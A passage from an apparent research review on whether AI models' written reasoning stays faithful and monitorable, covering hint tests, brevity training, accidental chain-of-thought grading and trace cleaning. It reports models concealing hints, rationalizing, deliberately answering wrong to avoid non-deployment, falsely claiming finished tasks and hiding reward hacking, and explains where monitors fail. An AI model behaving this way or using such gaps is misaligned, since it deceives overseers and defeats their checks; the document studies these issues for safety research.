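| Base model | 11% | 78% | not reported |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| After preference training | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 51% | 76% |

The base model has the highest rate of apparent hint concealment, mainly because it fails to write a normal response. In a post about the same experiment, Dhoot divides these cases into three patterns. In 85% of them, the model produced tens of thousands of characters of run-on text, often repeating the question, without discussing the metadata. In 9%, it answered first and reasoned afterwards. In the other 6%, it wrote no reasoning.

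Many of these responses may not have been influenced by the hint, in which case their written steps hid nothing. The base model chose the hinted option only 4 percentage points more often with the hint than without it, so it would probably have made most of its 11% of "hinted" choices anyway. Dhoot and colleagues call this result weak evidence and base no claims on it.

The genre of the prompt also affected how often the base model produced a usable answer. The rate was only about 55% until the researchers presented each question as part of a document of worked exam solutions, which raised it to over 99% but didn't prevent the run-on text.

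After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the hint most often and concealed it least. In about half of the cases that Dhoot examined, it worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and switched to the metadata's answer. One response ends, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why".

After preference training, the model was more likely to rationalize. It changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or reinterpreted the question until its working led to the hinted answer. To someone reading only the reasoning, this would look like a derivation. Writing out reasoning reduced the hint's influence in every other version of the model, but made almost no difference in this one.

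Reinforcement learning didn't significantly change how often the model concealed the hint, but it did change how. The model often cited other parts of the metadata, such as a "success rate" of 73%, as a reason for its choice. Multiplying the share of hinted answers that concealed the hint by the share of those concealed cases that didn't mention the metadata gives a rough estimate of how many hinted answers never mentioned it. The estimate is 22% after supervised fine-tuning, 25% after preference training and 12% after reinforcement learning, so the final version was the most open by this stricter standard. A monitor that flagged every mention of the metadata would miss few of the final version's hinted answers, but it would also flag responses that mentioned the hint and rejected it.

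### Why the stages can't isolate pretraining text

All four versions of Olmo 3 had the same pretraining, so differences between them can't show the effect of different pretraining text. Each stage of post-training also changed several things at once. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, for the 7-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, and preference training used about 200,000 pairs of responses and a different objective. A change in concealment after preference training could come from the responses, the objective or the extra training.

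Although this version is called a base model, it had already been through midtraining, which included the reasoning traces that made "Okay" such an effective cue. The comparison with the fine-tuned version is therefore between two models that had both seen reasoning traces.

Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and a second model would then predict the first model's judgment of a patient who differs only in age. If explanations raise the second model's accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of its errors, so the score is 25%.

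Mayne and colleagues tested 18 finished models and found scores from 11% to 37%. Scores rose steadily with model size within the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Models from different developers differ in architecture and post-training as well as training text, so the comparison can't show how much the text matters.

Researchers have not yet edited a large model's pretraining or midtraining text and then measured faithfulness. The researchers who replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" have already repeated Olmo 3's midtraining on edited text, and the same method could be used to test faithfulness. Researchers could put errors into the steps of some reasoning traces, leave the answers intact, and run replacement and hint tests on the resulting models.

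### Training problems that make reasoning easier to monitor

Earlier studies found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, although nobody rewards it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested whether the improvement depends on the training problems. They took two models that could already write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained them on different sets of problems for 800 steps each.

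They measured monitorability mostly with hint tests and the score that Guan and colleagues use. The table shows the average gain for the two models. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is any further change from that peak.

| Training problems | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
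| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on instructions produced the largest early gain, and the most varied mix produced the largest late gain. The early gain uses the best score in a period, so it includes some luck, and small values such as the one for science may mean little. On Qwen3-4B, training on science problems even made reasoning about science slightly harder to monitor.

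Instruction data also helped when it came later in training. The researchers trained models on the other three types for 600 steps and then on instructions for another 600. Qwen3-4B's highest score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without instructions, and the smaller model's was 0.57, compared with 0.42. These models trained for 400 more steps than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

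Better problem-solving did not reliably make reasoning easier to monitor. Instruction training alone made the smaller model easier to monitor but substantially lowered its performance. Among models without instruction training, those that followed instructions better were not consistently easier to monitor either. Xiong and colleagues conclude that instruction training matters more than how well a model follows instructions, perhaps because the training rewards a model for meeting every requirement in the prompt.

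The smaller model's average score was also lower after training on mathematics problems it could solve in at most half of its attempts (0.21) than after training on easier ones (0.39). The researchers suggest that the model found too few right answers to the harder problems to settle into consistent ways of reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192.

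The models were also less monitorable when the test questions were harder. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiment, in which harder prompts made models more faithful, but those prompts also made it harder to reach the answer without written steps. In most hint tests, a model can skip the steps by copying the hint, which stays easy however hard the question is. Harder questions therefore make copying more likely, though a complex hint is harder to use without writing out the reasoning.

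Higher monitorability scores did not necessarily mean that the models relied more on their reasoning. As scores rose, the models tended to attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and often less to the reasoning while answering. Attention is only a rough indication of what a model uses, but Xiong and colleagues warn that a high score could give a false sense of monitorability. A model might mention a hint because it attends closely to the prompt, and still not get its answer from the reasoning.

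A replacement test measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. Versions of Qwen3-4B that scored higher on hint tests usually also relied more on their reasoning by this measure. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed well on mathematics but less consistently on general questions.

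## What shorter or missing reasoning does to monitoring

A monitor with no reasoning to read can still check a model's final answer and actions, such as the commands it runs. Comparing monitors that see the reasoning with monitors that don't gives a rough idea of what they miss without it. OpenAI has made this comparison, and other researchers have trained models to reason more briefly and measured what monitors then miss.

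### Three kinds of test

The OpenAI study that introduced the monitorability score, by Guan and colleagues, has 13 evaluations of three kinds.

Intervention tests change the prompt and measure whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model. Hint tests are one example. In another, the prompt says the model won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. In one response, the model's reasoning includes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Another response gives only a wrong answer, so nobody can tell whether the model got it wrong on purpose.

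Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 meters before it decays. Physicists identified three ways to solve it, each relying on particular results from relativity. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of these methods, so the monitor should find that method in the reasoning.

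In outcome tests, the result shows what the model did. If a model's code passes every check on an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

### With and without the reasoning

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for most of their results. They gave it the reasoning alone, the actions and answers alone, or everything. It did poorly with only the actions and answers and much better with only the reasoning, even though it then had no access to what the monitored model had done. It generally did best with everything.

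Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, both across models and within a single model when the researchers changed its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks. The single-model result is better evidence because the weights stay the same. However, effort can change how a model behaves as well as how much it writes, so the cases to monitor may differ between settings.

The pattern had exceptions. Of the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to monitor from its reasoning but relatively easy to monitor from its actions. Every monitor was an OpenAI model, so OpenAI's own models may have had an advantage if they reason in a style that the monitors are better at interpreting.

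These results suggest that thought-skipping could make monitoring less effective. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating when it can read the reasoning and 40% when it can't. If a model skips its reasoning in 30% of the cases where it cheats, the monitor catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%. If the model skips it in 80% of those cases, the monitor catches only 50%. This drop may be hard to predict from the overall rate of thought-skipping. If cheating makes up 5% of responses, and the model skips its reasoning in 80% of those but only 10% of the others, the overall rate is still below 14%.

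Models may well skip written reasoning more often when the misbehavior is simple. In one set of tests, some models claimed to have completed a task even though their tools were broken or essential information was missing. Guan and colleagues found cheating in these tests that the reasoning did not reveal, whereas the misses they examined in the other outcome tests seemed to come from wrong labels. They point out that such a lie probably takes no written reasoning.

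In reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, changes in monitorability also largely followed the number of thinking tokens. Monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. On two question sets, o3 became harder to monitor as training went on, probably because it was thinking less about those questions.

Follow-up questions can recover some of what short reasoning leaves out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, describes asking a model questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while its earlier reasoning is still in context. This made models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the models wrote in response, as their replies were less forthcoming. The method therefore needs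 a model that will still write out its reasoning when asked about its answer.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

One of the study's results concerns the scale of pretraining, not the choice of text. OpenAI trained a series of models of increasing depth and width, with the largest using about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of effort and compared monitorability where the models were equally capable.

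A small model that reasoned for longer could generally match or nearly match a larger one at low reasoning effort, and it was easier to monitor. The larger model was probably harder to monitor because it does more computation for each token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down. A developer who chose the smaller model would have to pay for the additional tokens and perhaps accept slightly lower performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

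Xin found that larger models relied more on their written steps when they tracked letters in boxes. This is compatible with OpenAI's comparison of models at equal ability, where a larger model could get by with less writing. None of Xin's models could solve the longer problems without writing, so the larger models couldn't use their size to skip steps.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model pretrained on textbooks is easier to monitor than one pretrained on forum posts. It bears on the choice of text only indirectly, since text that improved silent calculation might have the same effect as added size.

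### Three ways to reward brevity

Developers often want shorter reasoning because every token adds delay and expense. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to shorten it. They applied each to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Think, using reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition mathematics problems.

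The first method cuts off responses at a fixed length. A response cut off before it gives its answer gets no reward, but the method creates no incentive to shorten responses that already fit within the limit.

The second puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and sets the reward to

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − α × |target − length|,

where α controls how much a miss costs in either direction. After training, the researchers ran each model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

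The third method compares the lengths of responses to the same problem. If three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their length bonuses are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, multiplied by a chosen weight. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. Unlike a fixed limit, this method keeps favoring shorter responses however short they become.

### Less predictable answers

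Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness with a score from Mayne and colleagues. Other models try to predict a model's answers, and the score is the percentage of their errors that seeing the model's reasoning removes.

| Training for brevity | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Fixed limit | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Comparison within a group | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
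| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings, but shorter reasoning alone does not explain the drop. The group comparison cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and its score rose. With the target method, the same trained Qwen3-8B model kept its score at 512 tokens but scored lower at 3,000.

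The main cause was that the models had become less consistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question, nobody can reliably predict its answers, however good its reasoning is. Across the 15 settings, the change in the score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length.

One of the tasks was to predict whether a patient has diabetes. Before the training for brevity, Olmo 3 answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. When reasoning about prediabetic patients, it still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the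 score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8.

This decline makes the reasoning less useful to someone who reads it to predict what a model will do next. But it is weaker evidence that the reasoning omits more of what led to each answer, because the researchers estimate that inconsistency explains more than half of the decline in most of the settings that got worse. Their estimate is only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with the two smaller targets, so the reasoning itself probably became less informative there.

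### What heavy shortening hides

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with two kinds of intervention and a monitor that read only the reasoning.

One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model might see material that reveals the user's politics, then have to say whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning chains still began by summarizing the user's profile and connecting it to the answer, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects".

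The other added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues believe A is the right answer. Most trained models again lost little, usually 0.1 or less. But with the 512-token target, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The influence disappeared from the reasoning in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the added sentence. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the share that the monitor classified as ignoring the sentence rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as support for its own conclusion, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that only searched for mentions of the colleagues would flag them, but one meant to identify why the model chose its answer could easily be misled.

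The training also made some models easier to sway. After training with the 512-token target, the false claim about colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's chance of giving the suggested answer by 31 percentage points, compared with 21 before training. This increased the number of influenced answers the monitor had to catch, when its ability to catch them had already declined.

The researchers conclude that the loss depends on how much shorter the reasoning is than the model's original reasoning, not on its absolute length. Olmo 3 with the smallest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with the fixed limit, but it scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Across all settings, the correlation between relative shortening and the loss was 0.68.

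That conclusion is tentative because all the large losses came from one method at its smallest target. The group comparison shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% on the prediction tasks but did not cause as large a loss on the medical tasks. The amount of shortening may have differed between tasks, but being told to think for 512 tokens could also matter.

### Why studies of length pressure disagree

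Earlier work on length penalties gave mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that such penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and confirmed this on toy tasks, with a penalty for exceeding a set length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, though their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Using Chinese may have let the models avoid the penalty, because written Chinese has no spaces between words and a simple word counter might count a long passage as one word.

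*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) examined trustworthiness, a broader property, and found that shortening the reasoning often reduced it in ways that reasoning benchmarks did not reveal. A form of preference training that included trustworthiness in its objective avoided the loss.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how training pushes models to shorten their responses. A generous limit affects only the longest responses, while a strict target or a continuing comparison can shorten all of them. A stricter limit doesn't always make monitoring harder, since Xiong and colleagues found that a model trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens was easier to monitor than one trained with 8,192.

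The rest may come from what the monitor has to detect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that a model can state in one sentence that it followed a user's suggestion, but may need thousands of tokens to explain a complex diagnosis. A test that checks only for that sentence can give reassuring results even when the written reasoning leaves out most of the explanation. Their tests also exclude long tasks in which a model uses tools and might pursue a hidden goal, because even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough.

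### Length and content

Longer reasoning usually contains more steps and more checks, so it is hard to tell whether length itself matters. Wang and Reid (2026) separated length from these steps and checks in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, but they measured accuracy, not monitorability.

The researchers sampled each of 25 models many times on the same problems. From these responses, they picked pairs that followed the same plan but in which one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They didn't rewrite any responses, so both were ones the model would naturally produce. Another model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't just compare results.

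Before this matching, longer responses seemed to reduce accuracy. For one version of Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. With the plan held fixed, the longer responses of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500, which is close to no difference. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate.

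The researchers then had a model label what the longer response in each pair added, without telling it which response was correct. Checking a result made a difference to whether the longer response did better, most clearly in the distilled models, while restating or elaborating on a step did not. In a separate experiment, padding a short solution with fluent but irrelevant text brought little or no benefit.

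Text that doesn't improve accuracy can still help a monitor. When a model sums up a user's political views before giving an opinion, it is restating the prompt, which Wang and Reid would count as elaboration. In the sycophancy test, such summaries helped reveal the influence of those views. A developer who trimmed everything that didn't improve accuracy might remove the text a monitor needs. The same pairing method could test this by comparing short and long responses that follow the same hint and checking which ones a monitor catches. No known study has done so.

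An experiment by Guan and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of length and content on monitoring. They rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the reasoning became much shorter. The rest of the decline came from worse content at the same length. Partway through training, the length stopped falling but monitorability kept declining, as the reasoning in some responses shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel".

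### Google's accidental penalty

A model can also learn to leave out the most important part of its reasoning even when nothing pushes it to write less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended.

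According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to only 80. Hacking words dropped much more than that, so the model may also have learned to discuss shortcuts in milder terms. If so, a monitor that relied on a list of suspicious words would have missed more than the 36.4% of shortcuts that were silent.

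In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Guan and colleagues had found a smaller effect when they penalized a model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly on impossible coding tasks but not noticeably elsewhere. They suspect that the penalty seldom applied because the topics seldom came up in training.

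### From penalties to training text

Pretraining text that leads a model to reason less will probably make the model harder to monitor, but nobody has shown this. The studies above shortened reasoning with effort settings and rewards, or hid it from the monitor.

Under a length penalty, a model tends to keep a sentence only if it improves the answer enough to offset the penalty for its length, and admitting that a hint influenced the answer rarely improves it. A model trained on short text instead learns to include whatever short texts of that kind usually include. This could harm monitoring less than a penalty does, since nothing singles out the admission for removal. It could also harm monitoring more, because an answer key or a terse textbook solution almost never mentions what influenced its author.

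The finding about relative length is also hard to apply to pretraining, because a model that learned brief reasoning from the start has no version with longer reasoning to compare it with. If reasoning becomes harder to monitor because it is shorter than the model's usual length, a model that has always reasoned in 300 tokens might mention a hint as readily as one that takes 3,000. If the cause is instead that short reasoning has too few tokens, the naturally brief model would be hard to monitor too.

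The inference is stronger for missing reasoning than for short reasoning, because a monitor with no reasoning to read has to rely on actions and answers, whatever the cause. OpenAI's comparison isn't an exact match, though, because its models did reason in writing and the researchers only hid that reasoning from the monitor. A model that writes no reasoning may be unable to work out a complicated way to cheat, which would leave the monitor less to catch. It could still misbehave in simple ways, such as claiming to have finished a task after the tools failed.

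## Choosing and cleaning text to keep reasoning readable

Developers can control reasoning traces more closely than the rest of a model's training text. They can choose which traces a model imitates, rewrite them, and later reward the model for keeping that style. These steps mostly improve legibility, which is not enough for monitoring. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a coherent trace might still skip critical reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

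### How DeepSeek cleaned its traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives one of the fullest public accounts of this work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and a basic format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages.

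DeepSeek began training R1 with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand cleaned traces. It sampled responses from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style reflects its design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much. R1 also learned from traces that had been edited to read well, which are no longer exact records of what R1-Zero wrote while reaching its answers.

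During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If the target is English and a 200-word chain contains 20 Chinese words, the reward is 0.9. A single Chinese word in a 1,000-word chain lowers the reward by only 0.001, so it only weakly discourages rare switches. The reward also ignores meaning, so a chain of English nonsense would receive the full reward.

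### What readability cost

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The table shows the full-sized model's percentage scores at several stages of training. CNMO is a Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

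| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on cleaned traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The models in the first two rows differ in training as well as readability, so the 18.9-point gap between them on AIME isn't a clean measure of how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable. R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model in the second row had only imitated a few thousand traces. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small number of traces.

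The final R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME but remained 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA. Some of these gaps may be a lasting effect of making the reasoning readable. They could also come from R1's general chat training, which R1-Zero did not have.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing languages helps a model. Xie and colleagues (2025) found that single-language responses to logic problems were more accurate than mixed-language ones. But a model might switch languages more often when a problem is hard, so this comparison doesn't show whether mixing itself reduces accuracy.

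### Filters that select for silence

Fine-tuning on selected long reasoning traces is a common first step in training open reasoning models. Qwen3's developers removed traces that showed guesswork, contained incomprehensible text or did not match their final answers. In a later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples and filtered out mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. Moonshot AI, by contrast, penalized length so heavily in Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning is at most a paragraph long.

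Removing garbled text seems fairly harmless. Filtering by reasoning quality is riskier, because it may also remove honest descriptions of bad behavior. Suppose 100 traces contain a shortcut, and 50 of them include an admission of it. If the filter removes 40 traces with an admission and 10 without, 10 with an admission and 40 without remain. The share without an admission rises from 50% to 80%, and a model that imitates the remaining traces may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect through reinforcement learning, but no known study has measured this effect for filtering.

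DeepSeek also put direct pressure on R1's reasoning in the last stage of reinforcement learning, when a safety reward model scored the entire response, including the chain of thought. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, which constrains the reasoning less.

### Detail matters more than length

A developer who rewrites traces also has to decide how long to make them. In *Breaking the Illusion of Reasoning in Polish LLMs*, Pihulski, Langner and colleagues (2026) tried to separate trace length from trace quality. They translated 22,571 of DeepSeek-R1's traces into Polish and had a language model rewrite the reasoning in three other ways, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged.

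For a problem about nine people in an elevator, the detailed version starts by listing their weights, while a childlike version begins "Oh! Elevator! Lots of people. Nine? Yes, nine." The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on each version. The table shows the percentage of answers a judge model marked correct.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average tokens of reasoning | Held-out reasoning problems | Average of six tests |
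|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.6 | 49.4 |
| Detailed | 2,523 | 43.7 | 54.0 |
| Childlike | 2,661 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
| Lengthened | 4,884 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Summarized | 444 | 38.1 | 35.8 |

The detailed and childlike traces are about equally long, but the detailed ones led to an average score 14.8 points higher. Doubling the length of the detailed traces made the results much worse. Pihulski and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the reasoning matters more than its verbosity.

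"Clarity" may not be quite the right word, because quality here means how much detail is relevant to the answer, and the judges chose the trace with more useful information. The childlike text does worse by that standard even where it is easy to follow, so the result supports keeping useful detail more than it supports making text easy to read.

The comparison is also flawed because only the detailed traces had not been rewritten a second time. Judges comparing each version with the childlike traces rated the lengthened ones nearly as highly as the detailed ones, yet the model trained on the lengthened traces had the lowest average. The rewriting may have damaged the traces in ways the judges missed, perhaps by loosening the connection between the reasoning and the unchanged answer. A fifth version that paraphrased the detailed traces without changing their length or level of detail would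 have tested this.

These results come from one model in one language, and the researchers measured accuracy, not how well a monitor could use the reasoning. Still, they suggest a risk in training on summarized reasoning. The summaries were less than a fifth as long as the detailed traces and left out the passages in which the writer backs up and reconsiders. According to Pihulski and colleagues, the model trained on the summaries failed to learn self-reflection.

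### Inheriting another model's omissions

That failure is a measured case of a model copying an omission from its training traces. Models copy odd wording too. In the Olmo 3 experiments, a model learned to start its reasoning with "Chicken". It is less clear whether a model can inherit a tendency to hide things.

This became a practical concern in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally let the systems that assign rewards see models' reasoning. Such exposure could have an effect similar to Google's accidental penalty. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed both cases.

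Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that if Anthropic uses these models' traces to start training later models, those models could partly inherit obfuscated thinking. It also suggests that the starting traces may include cases where a model clearly reasoned without writing all of its reasoning down, and that this habit could spread. It doesn't measure either effect.

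OpenAI measured the effect on the affected models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in monitorability but says OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

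The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marks down only those. The model could stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. It adds that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. It argues, but has not shown, that this could pass the problem on and may matter more than the accident itself.

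A commenter on the review worries that fine-tuning on any reasoning traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even when the model that wrote the traces was easy to monitor. The commenter is unsure how much this matters, since a model not fine-tuned on traces might reason in the style of its ordinary answers, which may be no more faithful.

To test for inheritance, a researcher could collect traces from a model before and after training it to hide its use of hints. The researcher would remove every trace that involved a hint, fine-tune two fresh models, one on each remaining set, and give both a hint test. If the model trained on the later traces hid its use of hints more, removing the traces that involved hints would not have been enough to prevent inheritance.

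Developers can't always tell whose writing a model is learning from. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 only on web pages and e-books. It didn't intentionally add synthetic text, but it found that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Will reasoning stay close to ordinary English?

Developers could do much less cleaning if pretraining on human text were enough to keep reasoning readable. Some researchers expect it to be nearly enough, but others expect reasoning to drift away from ordinary language during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the model uses words as people do.

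One argument for the lasting influence of human text comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers penalized length and rewarded consistent language. On long puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its reasoning becomes terse, drops verbs and abbreviates the names. The abbreviations often save no tokens. For example, "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the words written out. This pattern fits a model imitating people's hurried notes better than one inventing an efficient private code.

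The occasional Chinese words also fit this explanation. In one example from a model's reasoning, a wrong character is pronounced the same as the right one, which is a common mistake when people type Chinese by sound. However, these are a few hand-picked cases, and they concern where the shorthand came from, not how readable it is. People's private notes can be very hard for anyone else to read.

The best evidence for drift comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared versions of the model from different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first. They became more common, and the model increasingly used them for whoever or whatever might be checking or grading it, instead of something within the task. The model also used "Redwood",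 apparently after Redwood Research, for many things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Across five tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

The researchers had to review many transcripts by hand to find these terms. A readability filter would probably pass a sentence about "watchers", and a monitor might misunderstand it. This kind of drift may be worse for monitoring than obvious gibberish, which a reader would at least recognize as a sign that something is wrong.

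Those who doubt that drift is normal reply that o3 is an outlier and that other companies' models write much more ordinary English. The other side answers that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, and few of them say whether they did. Both replies are reasonable, so the finished models are poor evidence for either view.

Another piece of evidence for drift is now much weaker. An earlier paper reported that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote illegible reasoning on science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment using a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, no response scored above 5, and accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The earlier paper's author accepted that faulty hosting had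 contaminated the results. A developer who collected traces from a faulty host could unknowingly train a new model on illegible reasoning.

R1-Zero may be the most informative case, because DeepSeek rewarded it for answers and format without cleaning its reasoning. Its reasoning became harder to read, as people who expect drift would predict, but the two languages it mixed were both common in its pretraining text, so it was still written in human language. Pretraining seems to determine which words and styles a model can use, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will combine them readably or keep their usual meanings.

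### Do early choices last?

Cleaning text before reinforcement learning is worthwhile only if the effect lasts through that training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this for a different property, alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, a second on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. Each set had about 340 million tokens. All three versions then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions that require reasoning.

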